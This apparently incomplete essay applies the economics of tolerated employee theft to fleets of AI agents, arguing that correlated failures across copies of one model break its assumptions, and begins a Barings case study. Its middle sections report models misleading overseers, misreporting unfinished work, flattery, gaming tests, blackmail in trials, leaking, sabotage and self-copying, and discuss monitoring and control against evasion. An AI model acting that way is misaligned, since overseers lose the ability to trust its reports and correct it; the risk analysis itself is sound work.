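# Why tolerating expected losses fails when AI failures are correlated and catastrophic

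## Why firms tolerate some theft by employees

A dishonest shop clerk can steal only the money that passes through one till. If the till takes in $2,000 a day, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day, and most clerks who steal take much less because a drawer that comes up short every evening attracts attention. The owner could prevent almost all of this theft by paying a second employee to watch the first, but that would cost more than the theft itself. Owners therefore count the cash, check the refunds, dismiss the people they catch and accept the remaining losses.

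Economists, accountants and fraud examiners have extended the case for tolerating some theft to other employee misconduct and error. Companies and governments now give AI systems work that employees used to do, along with access to files, networks and customers, and some researchers have asked whether employers should also tolerate some misconduct and error by these systems. An employer that manages well enough with thousands of imperfect people might manage as well with thousands of imperfect AI agents. That depends on whether the argument's assumptions about employees also hold for AI agents.

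### Expected loss and tolerated loss

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that in a given year, 94 of every 100 clerks steal nothing, five take $1,200 each and one takes $14,000. The expected loss per clerk is then 0.05 × $1,200 plus 0.01 × $14,000, or $200, although no clerk takes $200. A chain with 10,000 such clerks can expect to lose about $2 million a year.

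The chain can reduce that figure by spending on audits, such as surprise cash counts and reviews of refunds and camera footage. The first auditors catch the crude thefts, and each additional auditor catches less. A simple formula for these diminishing returns puts the remaining theft at $2 million × e^(−a/$400,000), where a is the yearly audit budget and e is about 2.718. Every further $400,000 of auditing removes about 63% of the theft that remains. The chain's total cost is the audit budget plus the remaining theft.

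| Audit budget | Theft remaining | Total cost | Theft prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $5.00 |
| $200,000 | $1,213,000 | $1,413,000 | $3.03 |
| $400,000 | $736,000 | $1,136,000 | $1.84 |
| $644,000 | $400,000 | $1,044,000 | $1.00 |
| $921,000 | $200,000 | $1,121,000 | $0.50 |
| $2,486,000 | $4,000 | $2,490,000 | $0.01 |

The saving from one more dollar of auditing is 5 × e^(−a/$400,000), which starts at $5 and falls to $1 when a equals $400,000 × ln 5, or about $644,000. Total cost is lowest at that point, so the chain stops there, and clerks go on taking $400,000 a year. Halving the remaining theft would take another $277,000 of auditing to save $200,000, and cutting it to $4,000 would bring total auditing spending above what the clerks originally stole. The remaining $400,000 is the tolerated loss, meaning loss that an organisation leaves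 in place because preventing it would cost more than it saves.

The firm tolerates the last $400,000 of theft because stopping it would cost more than it saved, not because the loss is harmless. If the clerks became twice as dishonest, so that theft without audits reached $4 million, the best audit budget would rise to $921,000 and the remaining theft would still be $400,000. If instead better software made each audit dollar go twice as far, the best budget would fall to $461,000 and the remaining theft to $200,000. The remaining theft depends only on the cost of detection here because the curve is exponential. With other curves, it would also depend somewhat on the amount of dishonesty.

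### Where the argument comes from

The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its modern form in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. He added up the harm from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders, then looked for the level of enforcement that makes the total smallest. Because each further arrest costs something, that level usually leaves some crime unpunished, and Becker explicitly asked how many offences a society should permit. His offenders also respond to the odds of getting caught, so an audit prevents some theft by deterring clerks who would otherwise have stolen.

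Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied similar reasoning within the company in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). An owner who hires a manager bears what they called agency costs. These include the owner's spending on monitoring, the manager's spending on guarantees of good conduct, and a "residual loss" from the remaining gap between the manager's choices and the owner's interests. In the retail chain, $644,000 is monitoring and $400,000 is residual loss. Their argument covers far more than theft, since a manager who furnishes an office too well or avoids a difficult decision also costs the owner money. They objected to calling the residual loss wasteful because they thought this was like calling an economy inefficient for having scarce iron ore, when it is inefficient only compared with a world in which ore is free.

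The finance writer Patrick McKenzie applied the argument to stolen payment cards in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, and the title is now the usual shorthand for it. He imagines a new director of fraud proposing a target to the chief executive. A target of zero would be absurd, because the measures that stop fraudsters also drive away honest customers. For example, a shop that required a handshake before every sale would lose few trainers to criminal gangs abroad, but it would also sell few. McKenzie's *Fraud levels are a policy choice* later traced the line to Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*. Davies calls fraud "an equilibrium quantity" because the amount of fraud in an economy depends on how much people choose to spend on checking.

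McKenzie points out that the amount of fraud a seller should accept depends on its profit margin. Ignoring bank fees, a seller gains on average by accepting an order if the chance of fraud is smaller than its margin. A software company that keeps 90 cents of each dollar should accept an order that is 80% likely to be fraudulent, because a stolen copy costs it so little. A phone reseller with a 5% margin should reject an order that is 6% likely to be fraudulent.

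However, he adds that a business weighing these costs counts only those it bears itself. In cases such as identity theft, he notes, a company can run risks with other people's money, so the level of fraud that is best for the company may be far too high for everybody else. The retail chain doesn't have this problem with theft from the till, because the cash it loses is its own.

### How much firms lose in practice

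Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds people commit against their own employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the newest in its Report to the Nations series, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Till schemes, in which a clerk rings up a false refund or voids a genuine sale, had a median loss of $14,000. They ran for a median of 12 months and cost the employer about $1,200 a month. Even at the 75th percentile, the loss was $51,000.

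Across all types of fraud, the median loss was $104,000 and the average was $1,457,000, fourteen times as much. A fifth of the cases cost $1 million or more. The average of the raw figures would be even higher, because the analysts reduced every loss in the top 2.5% to the value at the 97.5th percentile. For till schemes, the average was less than three times the median, because the till limits the size of the largest losses. A finance director who invents revenue faces no comparable limit. Owners and executives cost their organisations a median of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees.

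ACFE asked each examiner for the single largest case of the period, so these figures are not from a random sample and probably overstate losses. Its well-known estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud every year is the examiners' opinion. Retailers measure their losses more closely, using the word shrink for the gap between recorded and actual stock. The National Retail Federation's *Shrink Accounted for Over $112 Billion in Industry Losses in 2022* (2023) put shrink at 1.6% of US retail sales in 2022. Employee theft made up 29% of that, according to ASIS International's *Internal Theft Sours Retail Relationships* (2023), which draws on the same survey. Together these figures imply about 46 cents of staff theft per $100 of sales. Shrink has since fallen, with several large chains reporting levels well below the pandemic peak in early 2026, according to *Retailers report shrink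 levels down from pandemic highs* (Howland, 2026), which quotes a loss-prevention consultant calling the problem nearly "a nonevent".

Card fraud is the best measured of these losses because every transaction leaves a record. Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) counts $33.41 billion of losses on $51.92 trillion of card volume worldwide in 2024, or 6.4 cents per $100. The rate was 6.6 cents a year earlier, according to Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026). Australia's rate was about 7.2 cents in the 2025 financial year, based on figures in AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. Banks and merchants could lower the rate by refusing more payments, but they choose to leave it about where it is.

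Some organisations tolerate almost no loss. An undated commentary from IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, describes the US Federal Reserve as running a "zero-loss control environment" for the billions of dollars in cash that it handles. The commentator estimates that finance staff elsewhere become uneasy once fraud reaches somewhere between 1% and 5% of a set of transactions, and that technology start-ups of the late 1990s might have accepted 10% in some areas. The description of the Federal Reserve is an outsider's, but the practice fits the theory well enough. If each missing dollar cost a central bank ten dollars, including the damage to public confidence, the best audit budget under the retail chain's formula would rise from $644,000 to about $1.56 million, and the remaining theft would fall from $400,000 to $40,000. The same formula that justifies tolerating some theft by a clerk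 therefore justifies preventing almost all theft when each loss is expensive enough. Banknotes in a vault are also easier to check than a year of refunds.

### Four assumptions

The retail chain's calculation is a good guide only if the losses have an upper limit and occur independently of one another, and the firm can measure them and recover from them. Few managers state these conditions, because they very nearly hold for theft from a till.

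The loss ceiling is the most that one failure, or one agent, can cost. For a clerk, it is roughly the daily takings multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. A ceiling keeps rare events from dominating the average. Suppose each clerk also had a one-in-a-million chance per year of costing the chain $10 billion. That would add $10,000 to the expected annual loss per clerk, fifty times the $200 from ordinary theft. Yet with 10,000 clerks, the event would happen about once a century, so the audit records would very likely include no example of it. Fraud specialists treat such cases separately. The IRMI commentator has auditors write down the one fraud that would put the company on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*. Some of the answers have little to do with money, such as a maintenance contractor who falsifies an aircraft safety inspection. Employees have occasionally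 caused losses with no useful ceiling, as a single trader did at the British bank Barings in 1995.

A firm can budget for theft when thefts are independent, meaning that one clerk's theft does not make another's more likely. One clerk steals because of a gambling debt, another out of resentment, and a third because a supervisor went on holiday. Over 10,000 clerks these reasons average out, and the chain loses about $2 million in most years. A firm that loses nothing in 99 years and $200 million in the hundredth has the same expected annual loss, but it would be foolish to treat that loss as a routine expense. Thefts by human employees are only roughly independent. In the ACFE cases, the median fraud by a lone perpetrator cost $55,000, while the median fraud by three or more people acting together cost $324,000, which is more than three separate thieves would usually take. Thefts can also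 be correlated when employees do not conspire. The IRMI commentary gives the example of a driver who fills his own truck on the company fuel card, which is a nuisance until the firm finds that all 25 of its drivers do the same. At the US bank Wells Fargo, shared sales targets led to misconduct by thousands of employees.

To arrive at the $644,000 audit budget, the chain has to know how much its clerks steal and how much less they would steal if it spent more on audits. The human case is weaker here than it looks, because theft is hard to measure. The National Retail Federation stopped publishing an industry shrink rate in 2023. NRF's *Loss Prevention* explains that retailers calculate the figure in such different ways that an average was no longer an accurate benchmark. Nobody is sure how much of shrink is theft, either. The federation's survey attributed 65% to theft by staff and outsiders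 together, while the consultant whom Howland interviewed thinks that theft and operational mistakes split the losses about evenly. It is still reasonable to assume that the chain knows enough to set a budget, because a retailer can afford to be wrong. If it spends $400,000 on audits when it should have spent $644,000, it wastes about $92,000 a year, and because the losses are small and frequent, the next stock count will give some hint of the error.

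A firm can recover from theft without getting the money back. In the ACFE cases, only 15% of organisations got back everything they had lost and 56% got back nothing, but 68% dismissed the culprit and 80% changed their controls afterwards. The firm covers the loss from that year's revenue and keeps operating. Averaging losses over many years works only if the firm survives those years, because a loss that closes the business also removes the future income that would have paid for it.

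### From clerks to AI models

Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, wrote in an online exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, that he thinks about using AI for alignment research much as he thinks about hiring. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. There is more work than people to do it, and good recruits help, but some turn out to be disruptive or produce work that looks good only because the manager is bad at judging it. Shah allowed that such risks are more severe with AI but did not think they changed the basic attitude.

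Kokotajlo accepted the analogy to a new hire, but added that the employer gets ten thousand copies of the hire, each thinking fifty times faster than everyone else. He then reviewed the conduct of Claude, Anthropic's model family, as if it were an employee. By his account, Claude does its job well about 98% of the time. In the other 2%, it seems to knowingly mislead the person in charge, for instance by reporting unfinished work as finished. It also flatters people, and on programming problems it sometimes finds the tests its employer will use to grade its work and writes code that passes them without solving the problem, even when told not to. In contrived trials before deployment, it has resorted to blackmail. He thought a human with this record would have been fired by now.

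Shah replied that Kokotajlo had too high an opinion of human employees. People also fail staged moral tests, he said, citing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Job candidates prepare for interviews, just as models come to recognise tests. Employees bluff their managers all the time and are better than AI at not getting caught, and senior staff are notorious for telling the boss what the boss wants to hear. He conceded that AI probably cheats outright on assigned work more often than humans do, though partly because humans take more care to hide it. As for dismissal, he said customers know AI behaves this way and keep paying for it. He also conceded that if Claude were as slow and expensive as a person, but otherwise performed as it does now, almost nobody would use it.

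Another participant argued that the list was one-sided, because a human programmer asked to add a feature also thinks about promotion, the next job and whether to leave a mess for a colleague, while a model's written reasoning is nearly all about the task. Kokotajlo agreed that models trained on short tasks are less likely to have long-term aims, but doubted that observing their behaviour added much to that expectation. Shah, who had defended the models, said that the evidence so far should not much reduce anyone's worry about AI systems scheming against their developers, mainly because current systems are not yet capable enough for their good behaviour to prove much.

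Neither man had a measured rate of misconduct for people to compare with the 2%, which was itself an impression. Misconduct that employees successfully hide never enters the figures. The rate for models also depends heavily on who is looking. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher complains of sloppy and oversold work from AI models but notes that he gives them unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, which likely makes these faults more common or more visible. In the discussion of the post, a lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to its tone but did not dispute its particular claims. It seems quite possible that Shah is right about the average employee.

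Suppose a retail chain's AI agents have an error rate no worse than the one it already accepts from staff. The chain still wouldn't know whether losses have a ceiling or whether the agents fail independently, which is what Kokotajlo's amendment is about. Shah replied that the chief executive of Google is already in much the same position, since a company with a hundred times as many employees also gets a hundred times as much done. He disagreed only mildly about how much the extra speed matters. But Google's employees have different upbringings, grudges and blind spots, which ten thousand copies of one AI agent would not.

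Others think the analogy with staff calls for more caution. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues urge the US government to treat AI models in sensitive posts as it treats people with security clearances. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The official definitions they collect describe an insider as someone with authorised access whose actions can do damage, whether through malice or carelessness. Models now meet both conditions. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the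 risk that human insiders pose. They add that it may even be greater, because most existing rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover models. They acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial testing before deployment, continuous monitoring, and controls that hold even when a model evades both. Their memorandum cites spies who hid their activities for decades. Intelligence agencies have never accepted some betrayal by staff the way shops accept some theft by clerks, so the memorandum's setting is much closer to the central bank's vault than to the till. But the memorandum compares the access and conduct of one model with those of one employee, and doesn't factor in how many instances of the model run at the same time.

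That number matters because of how companies make and deploy these systems. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a developer has to produce "this single set of model weights" and make it satisfy something like a hundred requirements at once. Every customer's agent then runs on those weights. From here on, a "copy" means one running instance of an AI model, with the same weights as every other instance. Copies do not behave identically, since they receive different instructions and most systems add some randomness to each answer. But their dispositions are more alike than those of any two clerks.

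A common fault is a defect that is present in every copy and appears when a shared condition occurs. Kokotajlo's cheating programmer is an example. If a model tends to exploit a grading test whenever it finds one among its files, all ten thousand copies have that tendency, including those that have worked honestly for months because they had no access to the tests. Dismissing a copy does not help as dismissing a clerk does, because the replacement has the same weights. The developer can retrain the model, which may remove the fault from every copy at once, an advantage over a human workforce. But retraining is also risky. Shah told Wiblin that a change meant to improve one property will have unforeseen effects on others, and those effects also reach every copy.

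## Ten thousand clerks and ten thousand copies: a worked comparison

Suppose a company employs 10,000 clerks, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of making an error that costs the company $10,000. A competitor gives the same work to 10,000 copies of an AI model. Each copy also has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10,000 loss, but all of these losses come from one shared fault. In 99 years out of 100, nothing triggers the fault and no copy fails, but in the remaining year all 10,000 copies fail.

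Real workforces lie between these extremes, and the pure cases are useful mainly because the arithmetic is easy to check.

### The expected loss stays the same

In a typical year, about 100 clerks make an error, for a total loss of $1 million. The copies lose nothing in most years and $100 million in one year out of 100, which also averages $1 million a year. The averages match because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the items are correlated. Each agent adds 1% of $10,000, or $100, to the expected loss, so 10,000 agents add $1 million.

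The strongest objection to treating AI failures differently from staff failures is that correlation plays no part in calculating the expected loss. The retail chain, for example, chose its audit budget by minimising the cost of audits plus the expected theft. A manager who finds that copies fail half as often as clerks could conclude that their errors cost half as much, and that anyone who worries about simultaneous failures is counting the same losses twice. The arithmetic is correct, so an answer has to show that a firm should care about more than its average loss, or that the average depends on correlation after all.

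### How far a single year can stray from the average

If each agent fails in a given year with probability p, and the failures of any two agents have correlation r, then once one agent has failed, each other agent's chance of failing in the same year is p + r(1 − p). When p is 1%, that chance is 1% if r is 0, 1.99% if r is 0.01, and 100% if r is 1.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a departure from the mean in the original units. The variance of the number of failures has two parts. Each of the N agents contributes p(1 − p) on its own account, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes r × p(1 − p). Together they give:

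Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 10,000 agents there are 99,990,000 ordered pairs, so the pairs dominate the total even when r is tiny.

| Correlation r | Chance that a second agent fails once one has | Standard deviation of the yearly loss | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $0.10 million | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | $0.33 million | 909 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | $1.00 million | 99 |
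| 0.1 | 10.9% | $3.15 million | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | $9.95 million | 1 |

The clerks' losses fall between about $0.8 million and $1.2 million in 95% of years, so a finance director can budget for them. With a correlation between agents of only r = 0.01, the standard deviation of the losses is already as large as the expected loss. An auditor who compared agents two at a time would hardly notice that correlation, because one agent's failure raises the other's risk only from 1% to 2%.

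*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from a language model. Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. The term comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household reveal less about a country than ten strangers do. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would produce the same relative spread. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use this number to measure how much separate evidence a team of language models provides. They show that if r stays constant as the team grows, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.01 the limit is 100, so doubling a fleet from 10,000 copies to 20,000 raises the effective number only from 99.0 to 99.5. They measured correlations far above 0.01 between copies answering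 test questions, although a wrong test answer is not the same as a costly failure at work.

Agents' actions are also correlated when they agree on the right answer. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) split the variance of the agents' average action into a part that shrinks as the population grows and a fixed part proportional to r. Yet in their simulated financial market, adding AI traders with accurate information brought prices closer to the true value. The traders did damage when they all received the same misleading commentary. A company therefore needs its agents' errors to differ, but has no reason to want the agents to disagree about everything.

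### Surviving the bad year

A wide spread of losses does little harm to a company that can cover its bad years with its good ones. Suppose instead that each company has $20 million of capital and must close if it loses more than that. The company with clerks would lose that much only if more than 2,000 of them failed in one year. That is about 191 standard deviations above the average, and its probability is a decimal point followed by more than 1,800 zeros. This figure should not be taken literally, because it is far more likely that the clerks' failures are not fully independent, but it does mean that ordinary bad luck will not ruin this employer.

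Each year, the copies have a 1% chance of failing and causing a $100 million loss, which would ruin their owner. The chance of ruin within 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

The $1 million average leaves out the earnings a company loses if it is ruined. Suppose each company would earn $3 million a year before losses from failures, or $90 million over 30 years. The company with the copies can expect to earn only about $77 million, because it may close before the 30 years are over. If nobody takes over the lost business, the $13 million in lost earnings and the $26 million in expected damage add up to a cost of about $39 million, compared with $30 million for the clerks' errors.

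If the law limits the liability of the company's owners to the $20 million they put in, somebody else bears the other $80 million. The owners' expected cost over 30 years is then about $18 million ($5 million of lost capital and $13 million of lost profit), compared with $30 million for the clerks. An owner who goes by these figures will choose the copies, even though they cost everyone together more. This is McKenzie's point about companies that run risks with other people's money, but here a clerk and a copy have the same expected losses, and the owner's advantage comes entirely from the correlation.

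Insurers hold reserves for bad years. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, applies their rule to companies that sell AI subscriptions with usage limits. Such a company should hold enough money to keep its chance of running out within a chosen tolerance, conventionally 1%. At that tolerance, the manager needs about $1.2 million for the clerks, including the expected loss, but nothing for the copies, because their chance of any loss is exactly 1%. At 0.1%, which Gomes recommends for catastrophic exposure, the reserve for the copies rises to $100 million.

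A better guide is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which is about $1.3 million for the clerks and $100 million for the copies. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), US Federal Reserve System economists Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee use a similar measure. They prove that, under their assumptions, a shared model keeps it above a floor however large the fleet grows. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how high that floor is for any real fleet.

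At intermediate levels of correlation, r alone does not determine the risk of ruin. Suppose two fleets both have r = 0.01 and therefore the same $1 million standard deviation. In the first, the yearly failure rate drifts smoothly around 1%, so some years are moderately worse for every agent. With a standard model of that drift, the chance that losses exceed $20 million is about one in three billion per year. In the second, agents fail independently except when a rare event makes all of them fail at once. An event with a yearly chance of about one in 10,000 produces r = 0.01, and it ruins the company every time it happens. The two fleets have the same average and the same correlation, but their risks of ruin differ by a factor of about 300,000.

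A company would need data from extreme years to tell these fleets apart, and very little of it exists. Gomes notes that there are too few historical losses from AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly failures cluster in the worst cases, so analysts have to borrow figures from cloud outages and software incidents. Routine errors are plentiful, but a correlation calculated from them may reveal very little about the rare event.

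### When simultaneous failures cost more

So far, every failure has cost $10,000, no matter how many others occur. But a company that makes 100 errors over a year can correct them one by one. If 10,000 errors arrive on the same morning, the company doesn't have enough people to correct them, its customers may find that the alternative supplier uses the same model, and the delays spread to other firms. This harm is convex, meaning it grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures.

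Suppose k failures cost a total of $10,000 × k(1 + k/1000). A single failure then costs almost exactly $10,000, but 100 failures cost $11,000 each and 10,000 failures cost $110,000 each. The expected loss is now $10,000 × (E[k] + E[k²]/1000), where E means the expected value. Since E[k²] equals the square of the mean plus the variance, the expected loss now depends on the variance of k as well as its mean.

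For the clerks, E[k²] is 10,000 + 99, which gives an expected loss of $1.1 million. This overstates their expected loss because it treats their errors as simultaneous, although most would be weeks apart. The copies have a 1% chance of a $1.1 billion loss, so their expected loss is $11 million. Between these extremes, the expected loss is about $1.1 million plus $9.9 million times r, or $1.2 million at r = 0.01 and $2.1 million at r = 0.1.

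The opening objection fails here. The expected number of failures is still 100 in every case, but the total harm is not the sum of separate harms from each agent, so even a manager who cares only about the average must know r. If audits reduced the harm at the same rate as in the retail chain, the best budget would be about $405,000 for the clerks and $1.33 million for the copies. That assumption probably overstates how much audits would reduce harm from the copies, since auditors can catch clerks' errors one at a time, while a shared fault may leave nothing to find until it causes failures.

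Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If 10,000 copies leak the same confidential file, the first leak does nearly all the damage. Suppose the total harm stops growing at 1,000 failures, or $10 million. The clerks still cost $1 million a year on average, but the copies cost only 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. For harms like this, correlation lowers the average loss. Duplicate disclosures probably belong in this group, while outages and attacks on shared infrastructure seem more likely to be convex. The factor of 1,000 in the example is invented, and the size of the effect depends heavily on it. If the worst harm has no finite ceiling, there may be no usable average to compare.

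### What ten clean years prove

Suppose both companies go ten years without a failure, and each wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. The standard method is to find the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Any higher rate is implausible at 95% confidence.

The clerks have worked 100,000 clerk-years. Solving (1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05 gives a rate of about 0.003% per year, close to the quick approximation of 3 divided by the number of trials. The copies have also worked 100,000 copy-years, but in each year the trigger either occurred for all of them or for none. Their record contains ten observations. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives about 26%, and a million copies would give the same answer. (The chance of ruin over 30 years was also 26%, by coincidence.)

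A fault shared by every copy, with a 1% chance of striking each year, has about a 90% chance of staying hidden for ten years. A manager who initially put the chance that the fleet had such a fault at 50% should still put it at 47.5% after ten years without it striking. It would take 299 such years to rule out a yearly rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

The same figure appears in research on safety tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% rate of harm requires 299 prompts without a harmful response. Evaluators can run that many in an afternoon, so a clean test is good evidence against common harms. At a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure.

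However, the calculation requires the prompts to be independent, and evaluators often write many variants of one template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one, because of the same design effect that determines the spread of losses. Kaur warns that putting this effective number into the confidence formula gives only a rough answer. For a fleet with r = 0.01, the bound after ten years without a failure lies between 0.003% and 26%, depending on how the failures cluster.

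Engineers who certify safety software have worked on this problem for longer. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independent tests can make the assessment "extremely optimistic". Software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests and still have an unacceptably high chance of failing when needed. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor needs further evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. Additional successes do increase confidence if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults.

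Developers often point to the number of tasks their models have completed. That number is informative in one important case, when all the copies share a fault but the unusual input that triggers it reaches them at different times. Each copy's work is then a separate test for the fault. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that a failure affecting one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear even once. A fleet of 10,000 copies that each handle 100 inputs a day would meet about 100 such failures on its first day, and the developer could then repair all the copies.

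The accidents with the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, had this pattern. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) assumes that the machines had run for a total of about 10 machine-years before the first accident in June 1985, and about 20 by 1987. Six accidents happened in the second 10 machine-years. One fault concerned a safety flag that the software increased by one each time instead of setting it to a fixed value. Occasionally the count overflowed to zero and the machine skipped its safety checks. The fault was in the software from the start, but the conditions that triggered it arose more or less at random. Six accidents in 20 machine-years is a rate of 0.3 per machine-year, so 10,000 machines would have had about eight accidents a day. Wide use would have exposed the fault almost immediately, but patients would have been terribly harmed.

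Wide use also covers ordinary conditions better than laboratory tests do. Kaur compared two popular collections of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. But neither wide use nor testing covers a condition that has not yet occurred. The trigger might be a particular date, a change in a data feed that every copy reads, or an exploit that an attacker has found but not yet used. A clean record under one set of conditions puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because all the harm may lie in cases that the record barely includes. The number of different conditions a model has met is therefore a more useful measure of its record than the number of tasks it has completed.

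### Should a state ignore the risk?

The calculation of ruin used a company with $20 million. A national government can lose $100 million and carry on, so perhaps it should be risk-neutral, meaning that it should look only at the expected loss and ignore how much the loss could vary. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made the best-known argument for this in 1970, when they showed that the cost of bearing a public project's risk can become negligible if the government spreads it over enough people.

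Suppose the state divides the $100 million loss equally among 100 million taxpayers. Each has a 1% chance of losing one dollar, an expected loss of one cent, and hardly anyone would pay noticeably more than a cent to avoid it. In general, the extra amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk is proportional to its variance. Splitting a loss among n people divides each person's variance by n². Across all n people, the total extra payment is therefore 1/n of the extra amount one person would pay to avoid the whole risk, and it tends to zero as n grows.

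The theorem holds even when the copies all fail together (r = 1). Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind as saying that the result comes from spreading the risk of an investment among many people, not from pooling many investments. So, at least for a loss of this size, correlated failure alone is not a reason for a government to be averse to AI risk.

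*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) sets out other conditions the theorem needs. The government must collect all the benefits and pay all the costs before distributing the net result through taxes. Each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows. That result must also be independent of the income people would have had without the project.

Many AI failures would violate the condition that the government pays all the costs. If a model gives dangerous advice to one hospital's patients or empties the accounts of one bank's customers, the losses stay with those people unless the state compensates them in full. Foldes and Rees make the same objection about costs that fall on small groups. They also point out that each person's share of a public good does not shrink as the population grows, since clean air is not divided among the people who breathe it.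 The same is true of a public harm such as an epidemic, because a larger population does not make the illness milder for each patient.

For a widely used model, the most important condition is that losses are independent of people's incomes. A $100 million accounting error is unrelated to whether the country is in recession. But a fault in copies that run payments, payrolls and deliveries across the economy could cause a recession, so people would have to pay for the damage just as they became poorer. The economist Shavell makes a related point that risk-sharing contracts don't cover a flood that hits everyone, because nobody has a surplus left to pay the victims. Foldes and Rees found that even the tax system can create a link between a project's returns and private incomes, and judged the theorem's scope to be "extremely restricted". In *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*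 (2014), Baumstark and Gollier blame a fallacious reading of the theorem for decades of mistaken public investment.

Governments still rely on the reasoning. According to the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, the UK Treasury's guidance ignores the link between a project's returns and national income, on the grounds that most projects are small compared with the economy. That is reasonable for a bridge, but it is a poor guide to a system that a large part of the economy depends on.

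The OECD also gives an example of how much a risk-neutral calculation can understate the value of removing a risk. Households consume 100 units in a normal year but only 10 in a flood year, and the chance of a flood is 20%. The expected damage is 18 units, but households with a fairly modest aversion to risk would pay 42.5 units, more than twice the expected damage, to remove the danger.

With the same degree of aversion and a 1% yearly chance of loss, how far people would go beyond the expected damage to avoid the loss depends almost entirely on its size. People who might lose a tenth of their income would pay about 6% more than the expected damage. They would pay about 1.5 times the expected damage to avoid losing half their income, and about 3.2 times to avoid losing nine tenths. A government can therefore treat a $100 million failure as an ordinary cost and spend no more than the expected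 damage to prevent it. If it applied that rule to a 1% chance of losing nine tenths of national income, it would spend less than a third of what its citizens would pay.

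## Barings and Wells Fargo: staff losses that broke the assumptions

The clerks in the worked comparison made their errors independently, and each had a fixed loss ceiling. Real employees sometimes break both conditions. At Barings, one trader lost more than twice the bank's capital. At Wells Fargo, thousands of employees committed small frauds for much the same reason. Those who would manage AI agents like staff can therefore object that employers already live with unlimited and correlated losses, so AI agents add no new kind of risk.

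### How one trader ruined Barings

In April 1992 Barings sent Nick Leeson to its Singapore office to set up settlement, the back-office work of confirming, recording and paying for trades. According to the business news site Zawya (2006), he began trading on the local futures exchange that summer, at first only for clients and other Barings offices. In 1993 the bank also let him trade on its own account, within limits. He kept control of settlement throughout, so he checked his own trades.

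Leeson's authorised trading carried very little risk. A futures contract commits the buyer to pay a fixed price on a later date. Futures on Japan's Nikkei share index traded in both Singapore and Osaka, and when the two prices differed slightly, he could buy in the cheaper market and sell in the other. Whatever the index did, the gain on one contract would roughly cancel the loss on the other.

Instead he made one-sided bets and put the losing trades in error account 88888. Such accounts normally hold mistaken trades until somebody corrects them. Leeson left this one out of his reports to London and falsified the rest, The Herald reported, so his superiors saw only profits and thought him a star. A separate settlement manager could have compared the exchange's statements with Leeson's figures, but in Singapore only Leeson was in a position to do that.

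Leeson still had to fund the losses he hid. A futures exchange demands margin, a cash deposit that traders must top up whenever their positions lose money, and Leeson got the cash from London. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, described the arrangement to Parliament in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Nobody in London independently checked Leeson's requests or compared them with known trades. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, although they had apparently lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral.

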